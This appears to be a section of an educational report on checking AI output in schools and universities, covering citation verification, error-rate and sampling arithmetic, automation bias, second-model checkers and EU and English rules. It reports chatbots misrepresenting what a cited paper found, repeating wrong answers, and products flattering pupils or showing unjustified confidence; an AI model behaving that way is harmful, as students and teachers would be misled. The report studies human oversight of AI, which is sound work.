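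In the secondary schools that *AI as a Teaching Partner* describes, teachers kept the final say over grades. Some started from the program's comments and reworded them, and described this work as more an opportunity than a burden. Some students in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) also wanted a person to confirm marks that counted, though they accepted automatic grading for practice. Staff on their course already confirmed automatic exam marks, which may have shaped this view.

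A teacher who sees the program's mark first may find reasons to agree with it. It would be safer for the teacher to mark a few pieces of work first, then compare the two sets of marks and check more of the program's marks if they differ.

### A student checks one reference

Suppose a chatbot tells the student that later school start times raise exam marks, and cites a paper with a title, three authors, a journal, a year and a DOI. The student can check this in three steps:

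1. **Does the work exist?** The student looks up the DOI and searches a library index for the exact title. The DOI should lead to a paper with that title. A bare entry in Google Scholar is not enough, because invented papers can have one too. If the paper can't be found, the student should not cite it.
2. **Are its details right?** The student compares the authors, year, journal and page numbers with the publisher's page. Here the first author is correct and the other two are wrong. The student copies the names from the publisher instead of asking the chatbot to correct them, and looks for a retraction notice.
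3. **Does it support the claim?** The student opens the paper and finds the results. Students slept longer after the change, but their marks stayed the same. The paper is real, and the chatbot's claim about it is false.

The student can still cite the paper for what it found. If the student had stopped after the second step, the reference would have been correct, but the statement it was cited for would have been false.

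The third step takes the most time and knowledge. The postgraduates who checked claims for HalluHard, the test of long answers with citations, needed about ten hours for a little over 120 claims, or roughly five minutes each. At that speed, checking an essay with 20 cited claims takes an hour and 40 minutes, and checking thirty such essays takes 50 hours. Instead of checking every claim, a teacher could ask students to hand in the sentence or table that each claim relies on, and then check two or three claims per essay.

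A claim without a reference is harder to check, because the student must first find something to compare it with. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes a typical case from computer science in which a chatbot misread a formula and gave a wrong result. A student who understood the formula could redo the calculation, but students who ask for help often don't understand it. According to the paper, the chatbot's printed warning about incorrect information may not do much good. The paper also notes that human teaching staff make mistakes but can recheck their own statements or ask the course instructor.

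### How many errors remain

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 statements for a course, and 40 are false. A checker who catches 60% of the false ones finds 24 and leaves 16, so the error rate falls from 4% to 1.6%. The result depends heavily on the checker. The table uses the highest and lowest detection rates from the experiments on learners. These rates are rough guides because the tasks were so different.

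| Share of false statements caught | Found | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Li and colleagues' learners) | 6 | 34 |
| 60% | 24 | 16 |
| 92% (Deutsch and Oca's engineering students) | 37 | 3 |

A second checker who also catches 60% would cut the 16 to about six, but only if the two people's mistakes are unrelated. In practice, an error convincing enough to fool one teacher is more likely than average to fool another.

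Checkers also reject true statements. Deutsch and Oca's students rejected 16 of 76 correct solutions, or 21%. If they did the same with the 960 true statements here, they would reject about 202 true statements and the 37 false ones, so only about 15% of their rejections would be right. They would probably reject fewer true statements in practice, since half the solutions in that experiment were correct and 96% of these statements are. Still, a school that counts only the errors caught will overlook the correct material its checkers wrongly reject.

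Staff who can't read everything can inspect a sample. If a random sample of 60 statements contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%. To see why, let p be the true rate. The chance that all 60 statements are correct is (1 − p)⁶⁰, and this falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If staff check a sample of 60 statements and find no errors, they can rule out error rates above about 4.9% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this limit. To rule out rates above 1%, staff would need to check about 300 statements and find no errors.

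This calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the checker catches every error. If the checker notices only 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 60 answers is compatible with a true error rate of about 8%. A sample of answers that students complained about, or of the first few answers each day, could overstate or understate the error rate.

In the example of 1,000 statements with 40 errors, a random sample of 60 would contain between two and three errors on average, but about one time in twelve it would contain none. Sampling can therefore help a school decide whether to trust a tool, but it removes hardly any of the errors. It would suit the 2,691 drafts that LearnLM's tutors approved unchanged. If someone re-read 60 of them at random and found no errors, the full set could still contain about 130. If they re-read 300 and found none, it could still contain about 27.

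### Why checkers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in aviation, medical diagnosis and other work. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. In one randomized experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer wrong suggestions, and people also corrected fewer when a correction took extra effort. The effect of effort is a reason to make correcting a suggestion as easy as approving it, as it roughly was for LearnLM's tutors, who could edit a draft before sending it.

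An experiment in *Is That Clear?* (November 2026) measured separately whether people notice a fault in a model's reply and whether they act on it. Researchers planted faults in the replies and recorded whether people named them when asking for changes. People did so for 38% of the faulty replies. They accepted the faulty paragraph 92% of the time when they had not noticed the fault, and 24% of the time even when they reported noticing it.

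Some other participants used a version of the model that first asked a question to clarify the request. They named 30% of the faults, which is not statistically different from 38%. But they named only 23% of the faults that were close to the subject of the model's question, compared with 37% of the other faults. They may have assumed that the model would get something right once they had answered a question about it.

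Knowing that a text comes from a machine does not always change what people do with it. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each revised a learning goal after receiving feedback from an expert, another trainee or a language model, without knowing which. They recognized the model's feedback only 36% of the time, close to chance with three possible sources. They rated it higher when they thought a person had written it, but how much of the feedback they used was related to its quality and not to who they thought had written it. This is mildly encouraging for teachers who review AI feedback, although the trainees were improving their own work, not looking for errors.

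Errors are also easy to miss when they are rare. LearnLM's 17 tutors reviewed an average of 213 drafts each, and the later audit found five errors in all, so at least 12 of the tutors corrected none of them. Someone who reads hundreds of good messages comes to expect another good one, and approval can become a habit. The tutors' comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 on a five-point scale during the trial, and 82.4% of them picked the ability to help several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. Both results are encouraging if the drafts are sound, but a tutor with several chats open has less time to read each draft. A high approval rate doesn't show that tutors read carefully, because they could also produce one by approving good and bad drafts alike.

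Fatigue probably makes this worse, but there is little direct evidence from schools. Most experiments on spotting errors last a single session, and LearnLM's tutors worked during class hours for seven weeks. Li and colleagues give overload as one reason learners miss a chatbot's errors, along with too much trust and a preference for quick results. Schools could measure the effect of fatigue by planting a few known errors in the material teachers review and comparing how many the teachers catch in the first and tenth weeks of term.

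Teachers, like students, may lack the subject knowledge to check AI output. England's Department for Education notes in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* that people can sense-check a result only if they have knowledge to compare it with. Yet Aila helped most when teachers were new or less confident in the subject, and teachers found it particularly useful for unfamiliar topics. The teachers who save the most time with Aila may therefore be the least able to check its output. A subject specialist could review those lessons, though that would use up some of the time saved.

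Time also limits checking. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reports a poll in which half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, a third said it had reduced their hours, and one in ten said it had increased their workload. Checking is only one possible reason for the increase. A maths teacher in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* said that when the output isn't good enough, "I have to re-do it anyway." If a careful check takes as long as doing the work, a busy teacher will be tempted to stop using the tool or to stop checking.

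### Programs and second models as checkers

Programs are better than people at checks with a definite answer, such as whether a link works. They also check the last item the same way as the first.

Peltekova and colleagues propose a more ambitious checker. It would split a reply into single claims, compare each one with a trusted database, score the reply for reliability, and alert teachers to doubtful replies. The design is untested. Peltekova and colleagues expect it to add delay and computing costs, and think teachers would need training to interpret the scores. A true claim may also be missing from the database, just as a real paper may be missing from an index.

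A second language model can judge claims that no database covers. Asking the original model again is the weakest check, because it may repeat its wrong answer every time, as GPT-5.1 did on some physics questions. A different model may not repeat the error, although models that learned from similar text can share misconceptions. The check is much stronger if the second model can read the source. HalluHard's grading system, which opened the cited documents, usually agreed with human checkers.

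Some tools already have automatic checks. Oak's Schools Week article, *How to get the best and avoid the worst of AI*, explains that Aila automatically evaluates the quality of its own output so that Oak can monitor it at scale. The LearnLM team first used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the tutors' edits by purpose. Researchers then refined the categories, and two expert tutors reviewed every pair of original and edited messages.

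If a program selects the statements that people check, they will miss any error it doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 statements, including 24 of the 40 false ones. A teacher who reads only those 100, however carefully, will not see the other 16 errors. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged statements.

### What rules and guidance require

As of December 2026, official documents consistently hold people responsible for AI output in education, but few specify how to check it. In its 2023 guidance, which has no legal force, UNESCO asks institutions to validate tools before using them.

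The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on education do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* classes AI as high-risk if it may determine someone's access to education or professional future, for example by scoring exams. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness alone may not prevent it.

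These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include education. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Only one, on quality management, had come out by then. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the oversight duty itself is unchanged. A separate ban on software that infers emotions in schools and universities has applied since February 2025. A general chatbot that answers the student's question about school start times would probably not count as high-risk, because its answer doesn't decide anyone's admission or grade.

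England relies on guidance. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, last updated in January, mainly for companies that sell AI tools to schools. Under these standards, companies should test each new version before release, support their claims with evidence and provide a way to complain. Products should not flatter pupils or show unjustified confidence, and should not give full solutions until a pupil has made a real attempt. The standards mention a teacher's approval as one way to control when pupils can switch from coaching to a mode that gives full solutions more readily. They do not require anyone to approve individual messages, and they set no maximum error rate. A product could therefore meet them without its maker or the school knowing how often it makes false statements.

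The standards are not legally binding, according to Third Space Learning's *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*. The company, which sells an AI maths tutor, also reports that half of teachers in 2026 said their school had no AI policy. The department does offer free staff training, including a module on why and how to check output, *Interacting with generative AI in education* (2026). In February 2026 the department was asked in a parliamentary question whether it had assessed how incorrect information in AI resources and tutoring affects children's attainment. In her reply, *Education* (2026), the minister Olivia Bailey referred to the standards and to trials in progress but gave no assessment.

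Universities tend to make individual users responsible for checking AI output. In guidance published in March 2026, the University of Edinburgh calls human oversight "the core ingredient" of accuracy and holds users responsible for checking any output they share. It tells them to verify facts and sources against reputable references. Lund University puts more of the responsibility on its teaching staff.

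Two of Edinburgh's other suggestions are weaker. One is to question suspicious output in a follow-up prompt, but a chatbot may change a right answer or repeat a wrong one. The other is to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. This makes its answers more alike, so if the most likely answer is wrong, the student will get it more often.
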